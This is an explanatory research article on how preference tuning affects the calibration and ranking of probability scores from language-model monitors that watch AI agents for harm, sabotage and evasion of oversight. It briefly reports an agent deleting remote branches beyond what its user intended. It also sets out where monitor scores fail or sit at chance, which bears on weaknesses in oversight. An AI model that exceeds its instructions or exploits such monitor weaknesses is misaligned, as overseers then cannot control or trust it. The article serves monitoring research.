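# Does preference tuning degrade the probability scores that AI monitors use?

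## How a language model produces a monitoring score, and how the score is judged

A language-model monitor is a language model that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and scores how likely they are to be harmful. AI companies use monitors to catch users who want help with something dangerous and AI agents that do damage while carrying out a task. Some monitors are specially trained on labelled examples, and the literature calls many of these guard models. Others are ordinary chat models given a suitable prompt. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) describes this practice as common because it requires no specialized training data. A prompted monitor with no labelled examples and no extra training is called a zero-shot monitor.

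The chat models behind zero-shot monitors have been trained to give replies people like. That training can distort the probabilities a model gives to its answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported very poor calibration in models tuned on human feedback. A monitor's alarm score is often such a probability, so the training may distort the score too. How serious this is depends on how the score is produced and what the person running the monitor needs from it.

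### From a transcript to an alarm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature that lets the company's coding agent act without asking permission each time. It gives the example of a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete every branch that matched. The user may have meant only the local copies.

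A zero-shot monitor receives this exchange inside a prompt. Martin and Roger's prompt contains the criteria (secret side tasks, sabotage, evading oversight), then the transcript, then an instruction to reply "1" if the transcript meets the criteria and "0" if it does not. Other monitors use "yes" and "no" instead.

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an internal state for every position, layer after layer. Each position can draw on earlier positions and never on later ones, as Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains for readers from psychology, and the answer comes from the state at the last position. Whatever the model has registered about the deleted branches has to arrive there. From that final state the model computes a logit, a raw number z, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits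 into probabilities that sum to one:

P(token) = exp(z(token)) / sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary

Suppose "Yes" gets 0.54, "yes" 0.06, "No" 0.18 and "no" 0.02, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens such as "The" and "I". Adding up the spellings gives 0.60 for yes and 0.20 for no. The monitor throws the rest away and normalizes:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

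This is the token-probability score. The last step is to compare it with a threshold. The deletion raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but goes through at 0.9.

When there is one token on each side, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(yes) − z(no)))), so the score depends only on the gap between two logits. This gap equals the log-odds of the score, log(p/(1−p)), which is about 1.1 for a score of 0.75. Trained guard models use the same calculation. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply it to the pair of words each guard was trained to produce, such as "safe" and "unsafe". In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) combine it with a threshold chosen on a small labelled validation set.

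Some details of this procedure can make the score misleading. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a family of guard models, adds up the probabilities of every token among the top 20 that contains "yes" or "no" after lowercasing. Read literally, that rule also counts "not" and "now" as "no". Normalizing also discards the probability on all other tokens, so the score can be 0.95 even when "yes" and "no" together hold only 0.02 of the probability. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark that scores yes/no questions this way, therefore computes the total probability on the two options separately.

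How often the total is small seems to depend on the material. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models put almost all their probability on the listed options, but its prompts were harmless sentences about simple matters of chance, such as colored marbles. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models' first-token probabilities often didn't match the answers the models went on to write. It warns particularly about sensitive topics, where the model may start a refusal instead of choosing an option. Almost all harmful transcripts involve sensitive topics, so anyone building a monitor should check the total before trusting the ratio.

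The prompt also affects a model's judgments. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general chat models as content moderators and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Across four models and three benchmarks, the swap reversed the direction of a model's errors in four of the twelve model-benchmark combinations, from flagging too much to flagging too little or the reverse. All four reversals occurred in two models, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B.

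Anthropic's deployed system is simpler than the pipeline above. A chat model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and gives a one-token verdict on whether to block. The model is prompted to err on the side of blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, this first pass had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and it missed 6.6% on a set of 52 real actions that overstepped what the user wanted. Anything it flags goes to a second pass that reasons before deciding. The wording of the prompt controls how readily the first pass blocks, as a threshold would with a graded score. A threshold is easier to adjust finely, provided the scores between zero and one carry information.

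### The training stages behind the score

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token of text, and the result is called a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for a family of models whose developers published the data and a checkpoint for every stage. The label "base" is slightly loose, because a later phase of Olmo 3's base training deliberately mixes in instructions and worked reasoning, which exposes the model to text that looks like a chat.

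Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the same next-token objective but changes the training text to example replies to prompts, which the model learns to imitate. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million such replies, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

Preference tuning then trains the model to produce replies that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict people's preferences, and the language model learns to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and works directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for a similar recipe. Olmo 3's reasoning version used roughly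 200,000 such pairs.

Many recent models then undergo reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A fixed rule replaces the learned reward model and checks, for example, whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. For Olmo 3, this stage used about 105,000 prompts.

A "tuned model" below means one that has had instruction tuning, usually followed by preference tuning. Many studies compare only the base model and the finished chat model, which can show that tuning as a whole changed the scores but not which stage changed them. Published intermediate checkpoints like Olmo's are valuable because they let researchers compare the stages.

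### Other ways to get a number

A monitor can also prompt the model to write a number, called a stated score, instead of using the token probability. Martin and Roger do this when the model reasons before answering, because once the reasoning has reached a verdict, the probability of the final token no longer reflects the model's uncertainty. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the token scores from one guard model that reasons first were zero or one.

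A number that a model states as its score is not necessarily a probability. Martin and Roger prompt the model to rate how problematic a transcript is from 0 to 100, with 50 to 75 meaning "suspicious". Ding and colleagues train their moderator to give a score that explicitly measures severity. A 60 on either scale does not mean that 60% of such transcripts are harmful, so asking whether the scores are calibrated makes sense only after someone has mapped them to frequencies.

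The remaining method is to run the monitor several times with random sampling and take the share of "yes" answers. If the model answers immediately and samples at its ordinary temperature, this share is a noisy estimate of the token probability. Five samples can only give 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and a transcript with a true "yes" probability of 0.01 will score zero about 95% of the time. The share is more informative when the model reasons afresh before each answer, because it then averages over different lines of reasoning. It also takes the most computation of these scores. Hu recorded token probabilities, stated confidence and the agreement among five sampled answers for the same moderation items, so the three can be compared directly.

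### Calibration and ranking

Write s for a monitor's score and y for the truth, with y = 1 for a harmful case and y = 0 for a harmless one. A score is calibrated if, for every value r that it takes,

P(y = 1 given s = r) = r

so that 80% of the cases at 0.8 are harmful. This is the definition that Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, use. With a finite sample nobody can check every value of r separately, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups the cases into bins of similar scores, typically ten of equal width:

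ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |average score in bin − harmful share in bin|

The Brier score avoids bins and averages the squared error of each case:

Brier = (1/n) × sum of (s − y)²

Both are better when lower. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures something else. It compares each harmful case with each harmless one and counts how often the harmful one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

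AUROC = (pairs where harmful scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all harmful–harmless pairs

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance performance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves that order leaves AUROC unchanged.

For example, suppose two monitors score the same ten transcripts, two harmful and eight harmless. Monitor A gives all ten high scores, but the two harmful transcripts get the highest. Monitor B gives each transcript 0.20, based only on the fact that a fifth of transcripts are harmful.

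| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Two harmful cases | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.20 each |
| Eight harmless cases | four at 0.95, four at 0.85 | 0.20 each |
| ECE | 0.717 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.650 | 0.160 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Alarms at a threshold of 0.5 | all ten | none |

A's top bin (0.9 to 1.0) contains six cases with an average score of about 0.96. A third of them are harmful, so the gap is 0.63. The bin below contains four cases at 0.85, none of them harmful, so the gap is 0.85. Weighting the gaps by each bin's share of the cases (0.6 and 0.4) gives an ECE of 0.717, which is very poor. B's scores all fall in one bin, where the average score and the harmful share are both 0.20, so its ECE is zero. Cruz and colleagues note more generally that a constant score equal to the base rate is calibrated by definition.

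A is still the better monitor. With a threshold of 0.97 it raises two alarms, both correct, although finding that threshold requires labelled cases. No threshold makes B useful. Yet the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is also much better for B. A low ECE or Brier score is therefore not evidence by itself that a monitor can find anything, nor does a high one show that it can't. As an example of the range among trained guards, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.095 and a Brier score of 0.098 for Llama Guard 3 over seven held-out benchmarks, against 0.258 and 0.207 for a small Granite Guardian model.

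Psychologists describe this distinction with the terms sensitivity and criterion, which Laubrock applies to language models. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two classes apart, and the criterion is the general tendency to give one answer over the other. Monitor A has perfect sensitivity but a far too lenient criterion for "harmful". Shifting the criterion raises or lowers all scores alike, so it cannot push AUROC below 0.5. A value reliably below chance means that evidence of harm is lowering the model's score instead of raising it.

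Real monitors can do badly on both counts. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) had Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, a tuned chat model, read 660 agent transcripts and judge whether each run had failed. Asked for a number from 0 to 100, the model wrote 100 for 640 of them and 0 for the other 20. The token probability of a failure verdict was spread over more values but was no more useful. It averaged 0.955 on runs that had succeeded and 0.937 on runs that had failed. Its AUROC was 0.433, with an uncertainty interval of 0.358 to 0.501, so it was at chance or somewhat worse. Task failure is a different target from harm, but zero-shot monitors use the same scoring method, and in this case recalibrating the scores would not have made them useful.

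### Confidence in an answer and probability of harm

Most research on the calibration of language models studies how sure a model is that its own answer is right, whereas a monitor has to give the probability that somebody else's transcript is harmful. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), for example, treats a question-answering model as calibrated when its probability for an answer matches the chance that the answer is correct.

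The harm score and the answer confidence are easy to confuse when there are two possible answers, because both come from the same pair of tokens. Hu distinguishes them. The harm score is P(flag), and the answer confidence is the larger of P(flag) and P(do not flag), so a transcript with a harm score of 0.03 has an answer confidence of 0.97. Liu and colleagues compute ECE on the answer confidence, comparing it with accuracy, while Cruz and colleagues compare the score itself with the frequency of the outcome.

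The two versions of ECE can give different results. For example, a monitor might give a harm score of 0.9 to 100 transcripts, of which 80 are harmful, and a score of 0.1 to another 100, of which none are. The harm score is too high by 0.1 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.1. Answer confidence is 0.9 for all 200 transcripts, and the monitor's verdict is right for 180 of them, or 90%, so the ECE measured on answer confidence is zero. Answer confidence treats a harm score of 0.1 as 0.9 confidence in a harmless verdict, so overconfidence in the harmful verdicts cancels underconfidence in the harmless ones.

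Splitting the cases by their true label recovers some of the information that the fold hides. In Hu's results, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B has an overall ECE, on answer confidence, of 0.368. Its ECE is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, because it flags 85% of harmless content with high confidence. Half of Hu's test set is harmful, so a monitor that sees mostly harmless traffic would have an overall ECE close to 0.730.

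The right score also differs between tasks. In a quiz with an answer key, a model that knows the answers should be close to certain. Cruz and colleagues chose tasks where even the best possible predictor would often give a middling probability, such as predicting from a few census details whether a person earns more than $50,000, because people with identical details have different incomes. Monitoring falls between the two. Many transcripts are plainly harmless, but some leave out what the monitor would need to know. If a user asked for old branches to be cleaned up and the transcript does not show whether that included remote branches, even the best monitor cannot know, and it should give the deletion of the remote branches a score well away from both zero and one.

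The definition of harm also varies between policies, which has no real counterpart in question answering. Ding and colleagues had annotators sort content into five levels of severity, then applied three policies for which levels count as unsafe. The strict policy counts everything above benign, and the loose one counts only the top two levels. A score that matches the frequency of violations under the strict policy will be too high under the loose one, even though the model and the transcripts are the same.

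In the older literature, the measure most similar to a monitoring score is probably P(True), from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt shows a question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true, and the probability of the "True" option is the score. Like a monitor, the model makes a binary judgment about a text in its prompt, but the judgment concerns a fact, and the text is often the model's own earlier answer. Some newer work evaluates predictions of harm directly. For example, *ProbGuard* (2026) uses both ECE and the Brier score to compare predicted safety risk with a target risk.

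Evidence about answer confidence is therefore only indirect evidence about monitors. If preference tuning makes a model overconfident about trivia, that is a reason to doubt its harm scores, because the same output layer produces both and the same training changed that layer. But we can't infer from this overconfidence whether the harm scores will be too high or too low. We also can't infer whether harmful transcripts still score higher than harmless ones, which matters more for many monitors.

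## Why pretraining produces calibrated probabilities and preference tuning need not

A base model learns by predicting text, and its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Preference tuning replaces that loss with a reward for good replies, which generally gives the model no incentive to keep its probabilities accurate. However, pretraining produces calibration only under certain conditions, and preference tuning can leave calibration intact or even improve it.

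### Why cross-entropy favors true probabilities

The pretraining loss is cross-entropy: for each token of text, the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose that after some prompt the next token is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the rest of the time. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The derivative is zero when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.611 at that point, 0.765 at q = 0.9 and 1.389 at q = 0.99. Overconfidence raises the average loss because 30% of the cases are "no", and each of those has a loss of 4.6 at q = 0.99.

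A loss is proper if the true probability minimizes its expected value (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*). Log loss and the squared error behind the Brier score are both proper, and for each of them only the true probability reaches the minimum. Accuracy doesn't single out the true probability, because every predicted probability above 0.5 leads to the same verdict and therefore the same accuracy.

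Training with a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. The calculation above describes only a model that finds the true probability for every prompt, and no real model does. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Negative cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and positive cases evenly between −1 and 3. In the overlap the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, but the fitted curve rises steadily through it, so its scores don't match the actual frequency of positive cases. A constant score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but the curve has lower cross-entropy because it separates the two classes better.

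### Calibration as having no easy improvement left

Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if relabelling its scores cannot lower its expected loss. Relabelling means replacing each score with another number that depends only on that score.

For example, suppose that only 60% of the cases scored 0.7 are positive. Changing every 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the average loss on those cases from 0.696 to 0.673, without any new information about individual cases. If 70% of them are positive, no other single score would lower the loss, because the loss is proper. A monitor that gives every transcript the base rate also counts as calibrated, because improving it would require looking at the transcripts again.

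A large network can learn a simple relabelling through a small change to its weights. If training has pushed the loss down far enough, it has probably made such changes already. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a version of this argument for base models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They multiply the probability of every text that the model rates above some threshold probability by a factor s, then renormalize. At s = 1, the size of the loss's slope equals the difference between those texts' share of the model's probability and their share of the real data. Unless the two shares are equal, some other s gives a lower loss. As they note, this only establishes calibration at one threshold, which is weaker than a low ECE.

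Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the condition to answers of any length. They first sort all possible replies into classes, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most likely class. They then consider every reweighting of this form:

new p(reply) ∝ p(reply) × exp(τ(confidence)) if the reply is in the top class

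new p(reply) ∝ p(reply) otherwise

Here τ can be any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such reweighting lowers its cross-entropy loss. For example, if the model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, reducing the weight of the top answer at that confidence would lower the loss.

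The proof is short. A reweighting adds τ to some of the model's logits, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. When the reweighting is very small, the loss changes at a rate equal to the average of

τ(confidence) × (confidence − 1 if the top answer is right, or confidence − 0 if it is wrong)

This average is zero for every τ only if confidence equals accuracy at each confidence level. Convexity then implies that larger reweightings don't help either. For a monitor that answers with a single token, the reweighting shifts the log-odds between "yes" and "no" by an amount that depends on the current score.

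To conclude from the theorem that base models are calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps, which they acknowledge having only partly proved. First, they assume that pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Second, they argue that a reweighting is easy to learn when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token. They prove that, given such predictions, a small additional circuit can carry out the reweighting.

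Strictly, the theory covers calibration only on the model's training distribution, though Nakkiran and colleagues treat ordinary quiz questions as close enough to it. A prompt that contains an AI agent's command log and asks whether the agent is sabotaging its user is much further from typical web text, so the theory gives less reason to expect calibration from a base model used as a monitor than from one answering trivia.

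Even on familiar text, a base model's probabilities describe what people write, which may be false. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A base model might reasonably give it a probability of about 0.5 as the next thing an author would write, but that is not an estimate of whether it is true.

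### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two trivia datasets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Every prompt included five example questions with answers. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 replies at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

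The models were prompted to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after written reasoning.

| Model and answer style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, full sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, reasoning first | No | Underconfident on both mathematics datasets |
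| Tuned, word or sentence | No | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Tuned, reasoning first | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration did not depend on size or accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. The result for reasoning helps test the theory because it uses the same base models and questions. A model that hasn't yet worked through a problem usually can't predict its own final answer, so the argument for calibration no longer applies. The models were underconfident when they reasoned because, on GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often had a much smaller share than its accuracy would justify.

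To test the mechanism more directly, they trained small add-on modules for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers on GSM8K, in all three answer styles. Where a module predicted this distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues also separated the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning in one family of models. They compared the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with a version that had only supervised instruction tuning and another that had supervised tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. We would expect this from the theory, since cross-entropy is a proper loss for the model's answers and the DPO loss is not. But the evidence comes from a single family of fairly small models, tested on questions with known answers and given examples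 in the prompt, which a zero-shot monitor doesn't have.

### The optimum of RLHF and DPO

RLHF starts from a reference model, normally the model after supervised tuning. It searches for a new model π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, reference)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(reply) / reference(reply)) over the replies that π produces, so it grows as the new model moves away from the reference. The constant β determines how heavily such movement counts. As Rafailov and colleagues show, the best possible solution is

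π(reply) = reference(reply) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

With only two possible replies, the result follows from a single derivative. Let q0 be the reference model's probability of "yes", q the new model's, and D the reward for "yes" minus the reward for "no". The objective, up to a constant, is

q × D − β × [q log(q/q0) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q0))]

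Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

log-odds(q) = log-odds(q0) + D/β

RLHF therefore shifts the log-odds of a yes/no answer by the difference in reward between the two answers, divided by β. The formula for this shift doesn't include the accuracy of q0.

DPO reaches the same formula without a separate reward model. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one reply to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the RLHF solution to express the reward in terms of π, the reference model and Z. When they subtract the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, Z cancels, which leaves

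chance of preferring "yes" = σ(β × [log-odds(q) − log-odds(q0)])

DPO chooses π to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible under this formula. Its loss is proper, but the probability it scores is that of a person preferring one reply to another. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, identify this as the reason DPO needn't give calibrated answers.

The two probabilities can be very different. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer "yes", that the reference model also gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and that β = 0.1. DPO fits the raters perfectly when it raises the log-odds of "yes" by log(0.7/0.3)/0.1, or about 8.5, which brings the model's probability of "yes" to 0.9999. Researchers call this excess over the human proportion "preference collapse". *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) argues that it carries over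 to multiple-choice answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are not equivalent when the reference model favors the rejected reply so strongly that even the RLHF optimum favors it. This matters if the goal is to make the model prefer what people prefer, but it doesn't seem to affect the formula for the shift. With unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a sufficiently flexible model, the DPO loss is still lowest at that shift.

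Limited data is a bigger problem for the formula. If the data records only one preference for a pair of replies, the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the shift grows, so no finite shift minimizes it. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this makes DPO's implied rewards tend towards infinity. Real DPO training stops well before that point, so the final probability depends partly on when it stops.

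### An illustration on the log-odds scale

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a reference model is perfectly calibrated and gives some group of transcripts a probability p of being harmful. During preference tuning, a correct verdict earns a reward of R and a wrong one earns nothing. The average reward is Rp for "yes" and R(1 − p) for "no", so the difference is R(2p − 1). If R/β = 5, then

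tuned log-odds = log(p/(1 − p)) + 5(2p − 1)

| True probability | Original log-odds | Shift | Tuned log-odds | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 1.0 | 1.405 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 2.0 | 2.847 | 0.945 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 4.0 | 6.197 | 0.998 |

Scores below 0.5 move towards zero in the same way, so 0.3 becomes about 0.055. The tuned scores are badly overconfident, but the tuned log-odds always rise with p, so the ranking of transcripts and the AUROC stay the same. Anyone with enough labelled cases could map the scores back to the true probabilities.

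This holds only if the reward is a function of p alone. Real preferences also depend on properties such as tone and caution. If raters tend to approve of a cautious "yes" when a transcript contains alarming words, whether or not anything harmful is happening, this adds another shift that differs between inputs.

Rewarding caution can put transcripts in the wrong order. In one hypothetical transcript, an agent writes exploit code for what is probably an authorized security test, and the true probability of harm is 0.6. In another, an agent politely reports tidying up files it may not have had permission to delete, and the true probability is 0.7. Without the reward for caution, their tuned scores are 0.80 and 0.945. If the reward adds 2 to the log-odds of the first transcript and nothing to the second, the log-odds of the first rise to 3.405, a score of 0.968. The first then ranks above the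 second, although it is less likely to be harmful. Relabelling the scores cannot fix this, because any relabelling that put these two transcripts in the right order would misplace others that received the same scores for good reasons.

A uniform reward for caution would have raised both scores without changing their order. The order reverses only if the difference between their extra shifts exceeds the gap in their log-odds, which is 1.44 here. That gap was only 0.44 in the reference model, so the reward for correct verdicts has made the order harder to reverse. If β is very small, the order reverses only if the extra reward for caution exceeds 0.2R, the difference in reward due to accuracy between these two transcripts. How well a tuned model ranks cases therefore depends on how much its training rewarded correct judgments compared with everything else that raters liked.

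The illustration also simplifies by assuming that preference tuning included yes/no verdicts on transcripts. Most preference data consists of ordinary chat replies. The shift on a monitoring prompt then depends on how the model generalizes from those replies, and the formula can't predict its size or direction. When replies are longer than one token, the shift in the first token's log-odds depends on the average of exp(reward/β) over the replies that begin with that token, so a few highly rated replies that begin with "No" can raise the probability of "No" considerably.

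### Why the best answer is not an estimate

Overconfidence of this kind follows from wanting good answers. Suppose a model's evidence supports "yes" with probability 0.7, and the model earns one point for a correct answer. If it says "yes" with probability q, its expected score is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, where the score is 0.7. A model that says "yes" 70% of the time scores only 0.58. To maximize its score, the model should therefore say "yes" every time, and it should do the same when the evidence supports "yes" with probability 0.6 or 0.95. Its chance of saying "yes" is then no longer an estimate of the chance that "yes" is correct.

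Users generally want this. Rafailov and colleagues point out that nobody wants a model to assert a common misconception in half of its answers because half of people believe it. Someone who asks a factual question wants the most likely answer, perhaps with a statement of confidence, and gains nothing if the model picks an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. Giving users what they want is a problem for monitoring because the operator uses the answer's probability as a forecast rather than using the answer itself.

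Unlike cross-entropy, the reward depends only on which answer the model gave, not on the probability the model assigned to that answer. Expected reward is therefore a straight line in q, so unless the line is flat, its maximum is at q = 0 or q = 1. Cross-entropy is a curve in q with its minimum at the true probability. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and concludes that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding expected accuracy. Kalai and colleagues add that if "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, a model does best by always guessing.

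In RLHF, the KL penalty keeps q away from the extremes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the penalty only opposes the pressure from the reward. In the illustration, where the true probability is 0.7, the two balance at a score of 0.945. With a penalty ten times weaker, the score would be about one billionth below 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general limit, in which all the probability moves to the highest-reward replies among those the reference model can produce as β goes to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that with right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, practical training tends to concentrate on a single correct output even when many exist.

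Still, none of this proves that preference tuning must damage calibration. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that whether the RLHF optimum is more concentrated than human replies depends on the reward, the reference model and those replies. If the reference model gave a 0.6 probability of harm to cases that were harmful 80% of the time, preference tuning that happened to raise the log-odds by about 1 would correct the error almost exactly. The paper also separates errors caused by limited data and imperfect training from errors built into the objective. More preference data can reduce the first kind, but a model that reaches the RLHF optimum will still have the second.

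### How supervised tuning can also miscalibrate

Xie and colleagues argue that supervised instruction tuning, which uses cross-entropy, promotes calibration when the training data represents the task. Their experiment fits this. They tuned Qwen3-4B on examples from the same seven benchmarks they tested it on, and its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Developers of general chat models usually can't match training to use this closely.

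A model trained with a proper loss learns the frequencies in its training data. If every example reply about hacking is a refusal or a warning, the model learns to expect one after every such request. That is accurate for the training set but misleading for a monitor that has to distinguish attacks from authorized security tests. Narrow data can therefore miscalibrate a model on other inputs even when training has worked perfectly.

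The labels can cause a similar problem. Suppose an annotator thinks that each of 100 ambiguous transcripts is 70% likely to be harmful, and labels all of them "yes" because that is the best single answer. Since every label is "yes", cross-entropy teaches the model to answer "yes" with near certainty. A reward that favors the best answer has the same effect. Labels that record what happened would avoid this, because about 30 of the 100 would be "no".

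Even accurate labels can make a model overconfident if the dataset is small and training passes over it repeatedly. If seven of ten similar transcripts turned out to be harmful, a model that can't tell them apart minimizes its loss by giving each one 0.7. A large model can memorize which seven were harmful and reduce its training loss almost to zero with scores near 0 and 1. Such extreme scores can give a much higher loss on new transcripts of the same kind, where always answering 0.99 would give an average loss of 1.389, compared with 0.611 for always answering 0.7.

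Calibration depends on the loss on new cases, so a low training loss isn't enough. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was overconfident. Developers had trained those models until they fitted small datasets perfectly. Pretraining mostly avoids the problem because it uses so much text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language-model developers usually stop training before the loss on held-out text begins to rise, whereas developers of classifiers often continued because accuracy was still improving. Instruction tuning uses far less data than pretraining, often over several passes, and a developer who chooses the checkpoint whose replies people like best may well train past the point where held-out loss was lowest.

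There is some evidence that supervised tuning causes this damage in practice. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on TriviaQA, and found worse calibration after supervised tuning alone and after reinforcement learning alone. Z1-32B, which had both, had an ECE of 0.12, slightly better than its base model's 0.146. These results don't fit a simple rule that supervised tuning preserves calibration and reinforcement learning destroys it. But these models reason before they answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect even a base model to lose its calibration in that setting. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about a monitor that answers immediately.

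## What has been measured at each stage of training

The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. It sorted the options into bins by the probability the model gave them and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The pretrained model's points lie almost on the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After tuning, the ECE was 0.074.

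The plots in the GPT-4 report compare only the pre-trained model and the final model. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) cites the report as evidence that RLHF in particular degrades calibration, but the plots can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of any supervised tuning that came before it.

An ECE of 0.074 is also small compared with some differences in calibration between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers given an average probability of 0.96, 93% of GPT-4's were right, compared with 55% of GPT-3.5's. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of training stages, but it shows that the degree of overconfidence varies widely among tuned models.

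### Separating instruction tuning from RLHF

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured each training stage separately, starting with pretraining. They used Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and many saved checkpoints. On ordinary text, every size had an ECE below 0.1. When predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia text, larger models and those trained for longer were clearly better calibrated. On MMLU, models of every size barely beat random guessing, but ECE still fell as size increased because the larger models put less probability on answers that were mostly wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues found no effect of size among newer base models, so size may matter mainly when a model is weak at the task.

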